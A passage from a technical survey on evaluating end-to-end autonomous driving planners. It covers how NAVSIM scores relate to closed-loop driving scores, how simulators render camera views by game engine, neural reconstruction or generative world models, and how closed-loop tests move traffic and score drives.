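| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 83.0 | 1 | 2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 89.2 | 2 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 3 | 5 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 73.9 | 5 | 4 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 | 61.7 | 6 | 6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 60.0 | 7 | 7 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 45.8 | 8 | 8 |

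The PDM Score has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Driving Score. Plain path error had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with the Driving Score among the seven planners in the earlier table. Of the sub-scores, progress had the highest rank correlation with the Driving Score at 0.83, followed by staying on the road at 0.71, time to collision at 0.59 and avoiding collisions at 0.45.

All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, so this sub-score had hardly any room to separate them, and the result doesn't show that collisions matter little. With only eight planners, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.90 runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.98. The interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and from about −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions, so another eight planners could easily put the sub-scores in a different order. Wang and colleagues also found that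 NC × DAC × EP gives the same 0.90 as the full formula, as does adding DAC and EP. They take this as an argument for simpler scores, but eight planners are too few to tell good formulas from mediocre ones.

Much of this correlation comes from the weakest planners, as with the correlations in the previous section. The bottom three are in the same order on both tests. Among the top five, the rank correlation is 0.60, and three of the ten pairs are in opposite orders on the two tests.

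SafeDrive's rank changes the most, from third on NAVSIM to fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues say it is so careful to avoid collisions and lane departures that it drives too slowly and loses points. This is plausible, but their table gives it little support, because VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which overtook SafeDrive in closed loop, made less progress than it did on NAVSIM. The protocol used for these Driving Scores also reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it. SafeDrive may still have run out of time or become stuck on some routes, but checking that would require its results for each route.

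Taking the figures from different papers adds further uncertainty. Most of the Driving Scores come from a single run, and repeated runs of one planner can differ by about five points. The gap between SafeDrive and Hydra-NeXt is seven points. Teams also normally train separate versions of a planner for NAVSIM's real images and CARLA's computer graphics, so a planner's two scores usually come from different networks with the same design. The planners also use image-processing networks of different sizes, and a larger one could raise both scores, which would produce a correlation even if the PDM Score measured nothing specific to driving.

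### Moving planners from logs into a simulator

*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested planners that others had trained on recorded or simulated driving, running them in closed loop without retraining. The study converted 421 of NAVSIM's harder scenes for use in MetaDrive, a simulator built like a video game. The conversion kept the lanes, traffic lights and recorded movements, and the virtual cameras had the same positions and optics as the real ones. Every planner used the same controller. In the main test, each drive lasted eight seconds, the planner replanned every half second, and the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

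Each drive's score was the share of the route completed multiplied by the average extended PDM Score along the way, excluding the progress term. The human's recorded drive scored 91. The best unmodified planner, openpilot, scored 65, which may reflect its training in simulators. Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's large driving model, scored 38.

Four of the planners also appear on the pseudo-simulation leaderboard, which draws on the same set of harder scenes.

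| Planner | Pseudo-simulation score | Closed-loop score in BridgeSim |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 54.5 | 42.8 |
| RAP | 39.6 | 52.1 |
| LTFv6 | 31.9 | 26.3 |
| LTF | 25.1 | 50.1 |

The rank correlation is zero. Four planners are too few to establish much, but the reversal between DrivoR and LTF is large. It might come from the driving or from the images, since MetaDrive's graphics look quite different from the photographs both planners trained on.

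Zhao and colleagues tried to separate these two causes. To isolate the effect of the images, they kept the car on its recorded path and changed only what the planner saw. With MetaDrive's images, the planned paths were much further from the human's than with the real ones. They then trained a network on pairs of real and rendered images of the same moments to convert the planner's internal representation of a rendered image into that of a real one. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and they concluded that the problem of changed images can largely be fixed.

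Zhao and colleagues call the other possible cause objective mismatch. A planner learns to make a four-second plan that looks good as a whole, assuming nobody reacts to it, but in closed loop the car follows only the first half second of each plan before it gets a new one. Several of the planners propose many paths and pick one using a score learned from logs. The team ran these planners twice, once picking paths by the learned score and once picking from the same candidates by the simulator's true score. The gap between the two runs grew once the drives lasted longer than four seconds. The correlation between the planners' single-plan scores and their driving scores also fell sharply beyond that length. The researchers therefore regard objective mismatch as the main cause of the poor driving.

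The test doesn't separate the causes as neatly as that conclusion implies, because the true score uses the simulator's exact map and the exact positions of other vehicles. If a planner misreads a rendered image and ranks its own paths badly, using the true score corrects that mistake too, and an image problem is then counted as a problem with the objective.

A comparison of two related planners gives better evidence. DiffusionDriveV2 is DiffusionDrive with further training by reinforcement learning on rewards computed from single plans. It scores higher than DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM, but in BridgeSim it drove much worse:

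| Traffic | DiffusionDrive | DiffusionDriveV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 43.3 | 29.8 |
| Reactive (IDM) | 45.3 | 31.9 |
| Vehicles that try to provoke a collision | 38.7 | 28.2 |

Both planners faced the same unfamiliar images, so the images alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten points in all three kinds of traffic. With log replay, the newer planner completed 46% of the route on average, compared with 61% for the older one, while its sub-scores for collisions and for staying on the road were each less than two points lower. Training on the scores of single plans had improved those plans but reduced the planner's progress along the route.

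The team also built a repair that needs no retraining of the planner. It translates the images as described, rescores the candidate paths, and keeps the previous plan unless a new one is clearly better. With log replay, it raised DiffusionDrive's score from 43 to 68, DiffusionDriveV2's from 30 to 61, and RAP's from 52 to 81. With reactive traffic, the gains were between 17 and 22 points. The tables give only the combined effect, not the separate effects of the images and the choice of path. The rescoring also relies on an accurate map and the current speeds of other vehicles, and it picks paths by much the same measure that the test uses to score the drive, so a real car would probably gain less.

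### When a short simulation is enough

A short simulation reliably finds plans that hit something or leave the road within a few seconds, and it distinguishes planners that differ widely in quality. A planner without random components gets exactly the same score every time, and three TransFuser models that NAVSIM's developers trained from different random starting points scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4. A team can therefore use the test to discard weak versions of a planner before committing computing time to closed-loop drives.

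NAVSIM is much less useful for choosing among the best planners. On its public test, Hydra-MDP, which won the 2024 competition, scores 91.3, SparseDriveV2 92.0, DriveSuprim 93.5 and DrivoR 93.7. The 0.2-point difference between the last two is smaller than the difference between two training runs of TransFuser.

Planners also have little room left to improve their scores. The human drivers' 94.8 falls short of 100 almost entirely because of progress, where they reach 87.5% of PDM-Closed's distance: (5 × 0.875 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.948. A planner that equals the human on everything else can beat that score only by covering more ground in four seconds than the human did. DriveSuprim already covers more ground, with a progress score of 91.3, but loses points on safety. It is doubtful that covering more ground is better driving, since the human may have had a good reason to drive more slowly.

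DiffusionDriveV2 shows that a planner trained on the score needs a closed-loop check even if its score has risen a great deal. Planners whose weaknesses take more than a few seconds to appear, such as slow drift or hesitation at junctions, also need one.

In September 2026, KE:SAI, which has organised the NAVSIM competitions, said that progress on the benchmark was beginning to level off and that teams were adding a lot of complexity for small gains. NAVSIM scores also don't account for a policy's memory use or planning time, so a high-scoring policy may be too slow to drive a car. The new AlpaSim competition runs in closed loop, limits policies to 16 gigabytes of graphics memory and sets a target of one plan every 0.1 seconds. Other researchers now use both kinds of test. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) scores its planners on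 NAVSIM and then, without retraining them, tests them in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders a new view after every move.

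## Building the simulated world the policy sees

A closed-loop simulator needs camera images from wherever the policy drives the car, including places where no real camera has been. Developers draw the scene with a game engine, reconstruct a real place from a recorded drive, or have a neural network generate the next video frames. With any of these methods, ordinary code usually keeps a list of where the car and the other road users are, moves them at every step and checks for collisions. The images have to match this list, or the policy could lose points for hitting a van that is on the list but missing from the image.

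### Drawing the scene with a game engine

CARLA, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues released in 2017, draws its towns the way a video game does. Artists build every house, car and tree from small textured surfaces. For each frame, the engine places a virtual camera on the ego vehicle, finds the surfaces in view, and shades them according to the sun, the weather and the street lamps.

The simulator places every object, so it has the exact position and speed of each one, and no one has to label the data by hand. A developer can also rerun a drive in the rain, or with a pedestrian stepping out half a second earlier, without changing anything else. If the policy then brakes too late, it is fairly clear that the change caused it.

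The drawback is the amount of manual work. Most CARLA benchmarks also use traffic situations that developers arranged by hand. *DriveE2E* replaces them with real traffic in digital twins, which are 3D copies of real places, of 15 junctions in Beijing. The team built them in four steps:

1. Cameras on poles around each junction recorded 100 hours of traffic, along with the state of the traffic lights.
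2. Software detected and tracked the road users in 3D. The team discarded scenes with incomplete tracks or too many traffic violations, and chose 800 clips.
3. The team corrected maps of the junctions against satellite and street-level photographs, took the surrounding buildings from OpenStreetMap, and added traffic lights and poles by hand.
4. For each clip, the team chose one recorded vehicle to be the ego vehicle and gave it virtual sensors like those of nuScenes. CARLA's stock models of similar type and size took the place of the other road users.

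Discarding clips with traffic violations makes the simulated traffic better behaved than real traffic at these junctions, so the benchmark leaves out some of the drivers who cause the most trouble.

The team used cameras on poles because a car's own cameras miss whatever is behind a lorry. To measure the effect, they removed every road user that the ego vehicle's cameras had not captured during the original drive. VAD's Driving Score rose by 3.6 points, UniAD's by 0.9 and AD-MLP's by 0.6, while the score of TCP, another planner, fell by 1.8. The team concluded that missing traffic makes the test easier, but the evidence is thin because the changes are small and don't all go in the same direction.

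The shortcut that works on nuScenes failed at the junctions. AD-MLP, which has no cameras, had an average path error of 8.36 metres, against 0.89 for VAD, and completed only 1% of the scenes without a collision or violation. Among the planners with cameras, the one with the lower path error again drove worse. VAD succeeded in 35% of scenes, while UniAD succeeded in 47% with a path error of 1.08 metres.

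The images are less accurate than the road layout. By the team's own measure, the twins' similarity to the real junctions is 91% for lanes, 90% for road markings and 50% for buildings. The team also trained BEVFormer, a network that detects vehicles in camera images, on images from the twins. It scored 0.632 out of 1 on the twins but 0.129 on real images from nuScenes. When trained on nuScenes instead, it scored 0.591 there.

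*DriveE2E* attributes most of this drop to differences between the sensors, such as how each camera processes and compresses its pictures, and notes that similar drops occur between two real datasets. The experiment can't separate the effect of the sensors from the effects of the graphics or the difference between Beijing and the cities in nuScenes. It also doesn't measure how a policy trained on real images copes with CARLA's images, which a team needs to know to test such a policy in CARLA.

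Most teams avoid the problem by training a separate version of the planner on CARLA's own images. This leaves the network that would drive the real car untested, but it may be good enough for comparing designs. The computing time is modest. A scene took 30 to 35 seconds with the smallest planners and about 100 with UniAD, so a large planner accounts for most of the time.

### Reconstructing a place from a recording

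Neural reconstruction builds a 3D model of a real place from photographs, so nobody has to model it by hand. The software renders the model from a position where the car's camera took a photograph, compares the two images, adjusts the model to reduce the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times.

One kind of model is a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns the density and colour of that point. To compute one pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera through the pixel, samples points along it and blends their colours:

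C = Σ w_i c_i, with w_i = α_i · Π_{j<i} (1 − α_j).

Here c_i is the colour of point i, and α_i is its opacity, from 0 (clear air) to 1 (solid). The product is the share of light that gets past all the points in front. Suppose a ray meets exhaust haze with an opacity of 0.1, the side of a red car with an opacity of 0.9, and then a solid wall. The weights are 0.1 for the haze, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the car and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the wall, so the pixel is mostly red. If the photograph shows a darker red, the software can calculate how to change each colour and opacity to bring the pixel closer to the photograph.

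Evaluating a network at many points for each of two million pixels is slow. 3D Gaussian splatting, the technique that NAVSIM uses for its shifted views, replaces the network with a cloud of soft-edged ellipsoids, often millions of them. The density of each one at a point x is

G(x) = α · exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is its centre, α its opacity, and the matrix Σ sets its size, shape and orientation. Each ellipsoid also has a colour that can vary with the viewing direction, which helps with reflections. To render an image, the software projects the ellipsoids onto it, sorts them from near to far and blends them with the formula above. It wastes no time on empty space, so it can render in real time.

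Both methods assume that the scene stays still. A van driving past would leave a smear along its path, so simulators treat moving vehicles separately:

1. Software or human annotators place a 3D box around each moving vehicle in every frame.
2. The reconstruction software fits the background and the vehicles as separate models. Each vehicle's model moves with its box, so all the frames that show the van contribute to one model of the van.
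3. During the test, the simulator puts each vehicle's model at its current position on the list.
4. The simulator places the virtual cameras where the policy has driven and renders the images.

*UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), from the company Waabi and the University of Toronto, was an early complete simulator of this kind. It uses a variant of the radiance field that stores what it has learned in a 3D grid, and a second network turns the result into a clean image. It can also produce lidar scans. The boxes are adjusted during fitting, because small errors in a box's position blur the vehicle inside it.

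Fitting one eight-second scene with 31 road users took 1.67 hours on a single graphics card, after which the simulator rendered 1.25 high-resolution images a second. A 20-second drive with one camera and ten images a second would need 160 seconds for the camera images alone. Gaussian splatting has since made such simulators much faster and easier to build. In the master's thesis *Training end-to-end planners in sensor-level simulation*, Álvarez Guinarte (2026) built one and found that it exposed planner failures that tests on logs had not revealed.

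### Why the images get worse away from the recorded path

The photographs in a log come from a single drive, so they all show the road from nearly the same path. Many slightly wrong 3D models can therefore reproduce them.

Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and looks at a painted lane marking 10 metres ahead. The software places the paint one metre too close and 15 centimetres above the road, on the same ray from the camera, so the image from the recorded position is still correct. If the policy then drives two metres to the left of the recorded path, the paint appears 22 centimetres to the right of where it should be. The error is proportional to the sideways distance, so it would be less than six centimetres at half a metre. Different patches of paint have different errors, so a straight line becomes wavy. Frames taken as the car approached would rule out some of these errors,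 but plain tarmac looks alike everywhere, and the software can fit different frames with different ellipsoids.

*HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes this distortion of lane markings and deals with it by adding knowledge about roads. The software flattens the ellipsoids that represent the ground and penalises height differences within each small patch, so the road can slope but not ripple. Matching measured depths hadn't solved the problem, because misplaced ellipsoids can still produce a depth image that looks correct.

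Other vehicles are also hard to render from angles that were never recorded. If the recording car followed a van for ten seconds, the log shows the back of the van and perhaps one side. When a reactive van turns across the ego vehicle's path, the simulator has to show the other side, which the camera never captured. Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming that vehicles are symmetrical and by learning typical vehicle shapes from many examples. Zhou and colleagues replace the vehicles that need to move freely with models of more than 100 real cars that others had photographed from all sides. The inserted cars seem to float, so Zhou and colleagues add a soft shadow underneath, as if the sun were directly overhead. The shadow looks plausible in many scenes but is wrong when the sun is low, as on most sunny mornings.

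Stray ellipsoids floating above the road can also affect the score. HUGSIM has no list of walls and trees, so it detects a collision with the background by counting the ellipsoids inside the ego vehicle's box, leaving out the ground and nearly transparent ones. Stray ellipsoids could therefore count as a crash that never happened. Zhou and colleagues changed how the software assigns labels such as "car" and "tree" to the ellipsoids, which removed many of the stray ones. The simulator was still in use in 2026, when *Latent-WAM++* reported that a planner trained on NAVSIM completed an average of 47% of each route in HUGSIM's 436 scenarios without further training.

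### Measuring the loss of quality

Where a real image exists, researchers can compare it with the rendered one pixel by pixel. Yang and colleagues fitted UniSim to every second frame of ten scenes and rendered the frames in between. The usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). If MSE is the mean squared difference between pixels, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, then

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE).

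UniSim's value of 25.6 corresponds to a typical error of about 5% of the brightness range.

Two metres to the side, there is no real image for comparison. Researchers instead compare a set of rendered images with a set of real ones, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts every image into a list of numbers. If m₁ and m₂ are the averages of these lists for the two sets, and C₁ and C₂ describe how the numbers vary together, then

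FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½).

A lower FID is better, and two identical sets of images have an FID of 0. FID depends on which images are compared and how many there are, so values from different papers are not comparable. The generated frames in *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026) have an FID of 7.04 on nuScenes, and UniSim's shifted views have an FID of 74.7 on another dataset, but this does not mean the generated frames are ten times better.

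Yang and colleagues also trained the detector BEVFormer on real images only and ran it on rendered ones. The table compares UniSim with two older methods, which they adapted for driving scenes. Free View Synthesis (FVS) shifts and blends pixels from nearby photographs, and Instant-NGP is a fast radiance field that doesn't treat vehicles separately. On the real images, BEVFormer scored 40.9 out of 100.

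| Method | FID, 2 m to the side | FID, 3 m to the side | Detection score, recorded path | Detection score, 2 m to the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniSim | 74.7 | 97.5 | 40.2 | 37.0 |
| FVS | 112.6 | 135.8 | 36.9 | 30.3 |
| Instant-NGP | 192.8 | 220.1 | 22.6 | 18.1 |

On the recorded path, the detector scored only 0.7 points lower on UniSim's images than on real photographs. The lower score at two metres is harder to interpret, because the detector might also have scored below 40.9 on real photographs taken there, for instance if one vehicle hid another. One measure can also improve while another worsens. When Yang and colleagues added training objectives to make the images look more natural, PSNR got slightly worse, from 25.99 to 25.63, but FID at two metres improved from 78.8 to 74.7.

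AlpaSim normally renders its images with NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction software, which uses Gaussian splatting. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) measures video quality with the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which applies the same idea as FID to short clips. NuRec's FVD rises steeply as a drive moves further, on average, from the recorded path. NVIDIA's scoring counts a collision or road departure only while the car is within four metres of that path. This limits scoring to the region where the images are most reliable, but leaves out what happens after a larger mistake.

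Some faults appear even on the recorded path. UniSim stores lighting as part of each object's colour, so a car that turns around keeps its sunlit side bright. It doesn't model indicators, changing traffic lights or pedestrians' leg movements, and pedestrians come out blurred. A policy that uses a pedestrian's posture to predict whether they will step into the road would lose that clue.

### Generating the next frames

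A generative world model doesn't need a 3D model of the place. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives a common definition, a network with weights θ that estimates

p_θ(o_{t+1} | o_{≤t}, a_{≤t}, c),

the probability of the next observation o, given all earlier observations, all actions a so far, and additional information c, such as a map. Sampling from this distribution repeatedly produces a video that continues for as long as the policy drives.

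*NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes how such a model can replace NuRec in AlpaSim:

1. At the start, the simulator gives the model one real camera image and a text describing the weather, the light and the surroundings.
2. The policy returns a path. The simulator moves the ego vehicle along it and draws a sketch of what the cameras would see on the way, with lines for lanes and road edges and boxes for vehicles and pedestrians.
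3. The model starts from random noise and removes it in a few steps until it has a short piece of video. The sketch, the text and the stored results from earlier frames guide each step.
4. The policy receives the new frames and plans again.

NVIDIA adapted OmniDreams from a general video model, using about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. It can show a mattress on a car roof, heavy snow or a pedestrian walking naturally, which are difficult to produce by reconstruction. The developer can change the weather by editing the text and the traffic by editing the boxes.

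Wayve, a British company, and Waymo have built similar systems. Wayve's *GAIA-2* (2025) generates matching video for several cameras, and can invent a scene, continue a recorded one or repaint part of it. Its successor, GAIA-3, has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2 (James 2025, *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*). GAIA-3 can also show a scene as another vehicle's cameras would record it. Wayve says in the article that GAIA-3 cut the rejection rate of its synthetic tests to a fifth, which implies the company had been discarding a noticeable share of them.

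Waymo (2026) adapted Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, to produce lidar scans as well as camera images. Engineers can control it through driving actions, the layout of the scene or written instructions, and can turn an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado and an elephant on the road. Waymo argues that reconstructed scenes break down when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, and that its own model stays realistic. It supports this with example videos but gives no measurements.

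### Invented objects, drift and disobedience

The model has to invent whatever its inputs don't show. If the policy turns into a side street that isn't in the first image, the map determines the lanes, but the model makes up the shop fronts and other details. This is harmless unless an invented detail matters for driving. If the model invents a child, a policy that brakes is behaving correctly, but the simulator's list contains no child, so the braking is scored as unnecessary.

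NVIDIA encountered the opposite conflict when it edited an unusual object into the first image without adding a box for it to the sketch. The resulting video often had visual faults and inconsistent movement. NVIDIA then trained a version with some of the boxes for moving objects left out at random. That version keeps the object in the scene and generates a plausible movement for it, so the test can include the object, but the developer no longer decides where it goes.

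Small faults also accumulate, because the model works from its own earlier output. NVIDIA divided 20-second generated videos into four parts and compared each part with real videos. The table shows the FVD for two versions of the model, one that learned from a teacher network that worked with short stretches of video and one whose teacher worked with long stretches.

| Teacher network | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
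|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short stretches | 109.3 | 183.0 | 258.3 | 409.2 |
| Long stretches | 95.5 | 151.0 | 202.5 | 268.4 |

Longer stretches slowed the decline, but the FVD still nearly tripled within 20 seconds. A policy's mistakes late in a drive are therefore harder to interpret than its mistakes at the start. Waymo also says that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations. *HelloWorld* (2026), a report on another driving world model, treats stable quality over long simulations as a requirement for practical use and adapts the model to its own output during training.

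The most serious fault a model can have for evaluation is failing to carry out the commanded action exactly. Driving logs contain almost only sensible driving, so the model learns little about what the view looks like when a car heads for the kerb, and it may show something closer to normal driving instead. If the policy steers 30 centimetres closer to the cones but the generated video shows the usual distance, the policy gets no sign of its error, just as in a test on recordings.

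OmniDreams counters this by drawing the sketch from the car's new position. To check whether the video matches the sketch, NVIDIA ran a lane detector on 1,000 generated clips. The detector's F1 score was 0.828, where 1 would mean it found every lane line with no false ones. Some of the errors come from the detector itself.

FVD measures how much generated videos resemble recorded ones, so a low FVD doesn't show that a model's video follows the driving commands. A model that always showed a car in the middle of its lane, whatever the command, would do very well on it. When NVIDIA replayed policies' paths through both NuRec and OmniDreams, OmniDreams had a much more stable FVD at large distances from the recorded path. This supports NVIDIA's claim that OmniDreams produces realistic video far from the recorded path, but it doesn't show that the video matches where the car should be.

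The model also generates its frames in batches. The four-camera version generates 16 at a time, which cover 533 milliseconds at 30 frames a second. The simulator has to fix every vehicle's movement for the whole batch in advance, so the policy can plan only about twice a second. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7.4 metres between plans. A policy that normally plans ten times a second therefore can't react as quickly in this test as it normally would.

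Generating the frames takes a lot of computing power. One NVIDIA GB300 processor can generate 68 frames a second for a single camera, but NVIDIA used 16 of them to reach 105 frames a second with four cameras. But a new scene requires only a first image, a map and the positions of the road users, with no reconstruction.

### Repairing rendered frames

Some developers combine the two techniques, using reconstruction to determine where everything is and a generative model to clean up the picture. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test rare dangerous situations like those in Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. The developer describes a situation in words. One model creates a matching 3D object, such as an unusual obstacle, and another chooses a sensible place for it in a reconstructed scene. A video model then corrects two common faults,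 the blur in views away from the recorded path and the visible mismatch between an inserted object and its background. It keeps these corrections consistent from frame to frame so that objects don't flicker. The benchmark has 300 scenarios of eight types.

NVIDIA trained a version of OmniDreams to make similar repairs, using pairs of faulty renderings and clean images. The model starts from the faulty rendering instead of random noise, so the scene layout and camera position stay largely the same. NVIDIA demonstrates the results only with example images.

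Repairing an image can hide a fault instead of removing it. A blurred shape at the roadside might be a bin or a crouching person, and a model trained to produce sharp pictures will draw one or the other, even though the information needed to tell which is right is missing. Developers can check for this by comparing the repaired image with the simulator's list of objects, at least for objects on the list.

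### Realism for the policy instead of for people

Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) reports that Wang Liang, who heads the technical committee of Baidu's autonomous driving group, described a world model for driving as an "examiner verifying the safety of driverless driving" instead of a painter of videos. A simulated scene that looks real to a person may still be a poor test of a policy. Few people would notice a lane marking that is 22 centimetres out of place, but a policy might steer by it. Conversely, a policy may drive normally past buildings that anyone would recognise as fake.

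The policy should respond to the rendered image as it would to the real one. NVIDIA's measurements of three versions of OmniDreams show that how well a simulator achieves this can differ from how realistic its images are in general. The detection score measures how reliably BEVFormer found vehicles where the sketch had placed them.

| Version of OmniDreams | FVD (lower is better) | Vehicle detection (higher is better) | Lane detection (higher is better) |
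|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage of training | 31.7 | 0.221 | 0.775 |
| Final | 24.8 | 0.400 | 0.828 |
| Final, with a faster image decoder | 45.4 | 0.376 | 0.813 |

The version with the faster decoder has the worst FVD, but the detector found vehicles in its videos far more reliably than in those from the earlier stage. A developer who chose between the two by FVD would pick the wrong one for testing a driving policy.

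Along the recorded path, researchers can test whether a policy reacts to rendered images as it does to real ones. They render the recorded moments from the original camera positions, run the policy on both sets of images, and compare the outputs. Yang and colleagues tested UniSim this way with a driving system that detected vehicles, predicted their movement and then planned a path, and that was trained only on real data. They treated the detections in the real images as correct, and by that standard the detections in UniSim's images scored 0.82 out of 1. The predicted paths of other vehicles differed by an average of 1.68 metres over six seconds, and the ego vehicle's planned position five seconds ahead differed by 6.09 metres.

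These differences are much larger than the 0.7-point drop in the detection score suggests. The average score barely changes if the detector misses one car and finds another, but the planner may respond differently to the two. But the planning figure comes from only nine scenes, and it is a distance, so it has the same weakness as displacement error. The planner's output may also change after small changes to a real image, and a comparison of slightly altered photographs would have shown how much of the 6.09 metres comes from this sensitivity.

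Comparing scores for the resulting driving is more informative. Cao and colleagues did this and found that LTF scored almost the same on real and rendered images from the recorded positions. NVIDIA compared two image sources over whole drives. Four policies drove 501 scenes for 20 seconds each in AlpaSim, once with images from NuRec and once with images from OmniDreams, with the same traffic and physics. The policies ranked in the same order with both image sources when NVIDIA counted collisions and road departures together.

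NVIDIA calls this agreement direct evidence that OmniDreams represents the real world faithfully. That claim is too strong, because OmniDreams and NuRec are both simulators and could rank the policies in the same wrong order. Three of the four policies were the same Alpamayo model using four, two or one of its cameras, so most of the order was predictable. The fourth, which performed best in both simulators, was built from OmniDreams. Familiar images may have helped it in OmniDreams, but they can't explain its lead with NuRec.

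These comparisons cannot test the rendered images where they are worst, because a log has no real photograph from two metres to the side. A developer could record the same street twice, one lane apart, reconstruct it from the first drive and compare the renderings with photographs from the second. The traffic and light would have changed between drives, so the comparison would work best for the road surface and buildings. When a policy crashes after leaving the recorded path, poor images may have contributed, so developers have reason to check the rendered frames before blaming the policy.

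The choice of image source depends on what the test is meant to find out. This table compares the three:

| | Game engine | Neural reconstruction | Generative world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | CARLA, *DriveE2E* | UniSim, HUGSIM, NuRec in AlpaSim | OmniDreams, GAIA-3, Waymo World Model |
| Needed for a new place | Modelling by hand | One recorded drive and an hour or two of computing | One image, a map and the positions of road users |
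| Computing per frame | Low | Low with Gaussian splatting, higher with radiance fields | High |
| Most reliable for | Exact positions and labels; changing one thing at a time | The look of a real place, close to the recorded path | Unusual weather, rare objects, walking pedestrians |
| Typical faults | Images unlike those of a real camera | Distorted lanes and unseen sides of vehicles; fixed lighting | Invented objects, drift over time, inexact response to actions |
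| Best suited to | Comparing designs and finding the cause of a failure | Testing a policy trained on real images, on drives that stay near the log | Rare events and large departures from the log, after checking that frames match the simulator's list |

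## Running a closed-loop test and scoring it

Rendering supplies the images, but a closed-loop test also needs software that drives the car along the plan, moves the traffic and scores the drive. Each of these parts can change the result even if the policy stays the same.

### One drive, step by step

The steps below follow one drive past the construction zone, with the timings of the AlpaSim competition.

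1. The simulator places the ego vehicle and the other road users where the log has them. According to *Argus* (2026), a report on a policy tested in AlpaSim, the car then follows the recording for 1.7 seconds, which gives the policy some past images. After that the policy takes over.
2. The simulator renders the camera images and sends them to the policy with the car's motion, a map and the route ahead, but no speed limit.
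3. The policy returns a path for the next few seconds.
4. A controller works out the steering angle and acceleration that will keep the car close to this path.
5. A vehicle model calculates where the car will be 0.1 seconds later.
6. The simulator moves the other road users forward by the same 0.1 seconds.
7. The simulator checks for collisions and road departures, then renders new images from the car's new position, and the cycle repeats.

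For step 5, many simulators use the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, write it as

dx/dt = v cos θ, dy/dt = v sin θ, dθ/dt = v tan δ / L, dv/dt = a,

where x and y are the position, θ the heading, v the speed, L the distance between the axles, δ the steering angle and a the acceleration. Take a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, driving at 10 metres per second with the wheels turned by 5 degrees. In one step of 0.1 seconds it moves forward one metre and turns by 1.9 degrees. The model has no friction, so the car takes a bend on wet leaves as well as on dry tarmac. It also leaves out suspension and the delay between a command and the car's response.

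### Who drives the other cars

With log replay, the other road users can drive into the ego vehicle through no fault of the policy. Suppose a car follows 20 metres behind the ego vehicle, both travelling at 15 metres per second, and the policy brakes at 3 m/s² where the human kept going. A real driver would brake too, but the replayed car keeps its speed and hits the ego vehicle after 3.7 seconds.

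Many scoring rules excuse such collisions, but the replayed traffic can still distort the result. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues made their policy stop exactly where the human had stopped, and for as long, but the score did not improve measurably. They say this is because the scoring ignores traffic lights, and because the replayed car behind runs into the car if it stops on time but sets off a little late.

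Replay can also make driving too easy. If a recorded driver stopped to let the human driver through, the replayed car will stop for any policy that arrives at about the same time. Road users who enter the recording late can appear suddenly in the ego vehicle's way. The simulator in *DriveZero* (2026), a report from the carmaker Xiaomi, adds such a road user only if the ego vehicle is within 5 metres and 20 degrees of its recorded pose and doing so would not cause a collision.

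The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), whose acceleration formula appeared earlier, lets vehicles respond to the car in front. Each vehicle speeds up towards its target speed and slows down as the gap ahead shrinks below the desired gap

s* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab)).

Here s₀ is the gap when standing still, T the time gap the driver likes to keep to the car ahead, Δv the speed at which the gap is closing, a the maximum acceleration and b a comfortable rate of braking. Suppose the van at the construction zone drives at 10 m/s and has a desired speed of 15 m/s, with s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1.5 seconds, a = 1 m/s² and an exponent δ of 4. When the car ahead drives at the same speed, the van's desired gap is 17 metres. If it is 20 metres behind that car, it holds its speed almost exactly. If the ego vehicle pulls in 8.5 metres ahead of it at the same speed, the van brakes at 3.2 m/s².

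A policy can exploit this because the van always makes room, however aggressive the manoeuvre, whereas a real driver might accelerate to close the gap. IDM also covers only vehicles. In nuPlan's reactive mode, pedestrians still follow their recorded paths, so they may walk into a car that has stopped where the human driver's car never was.

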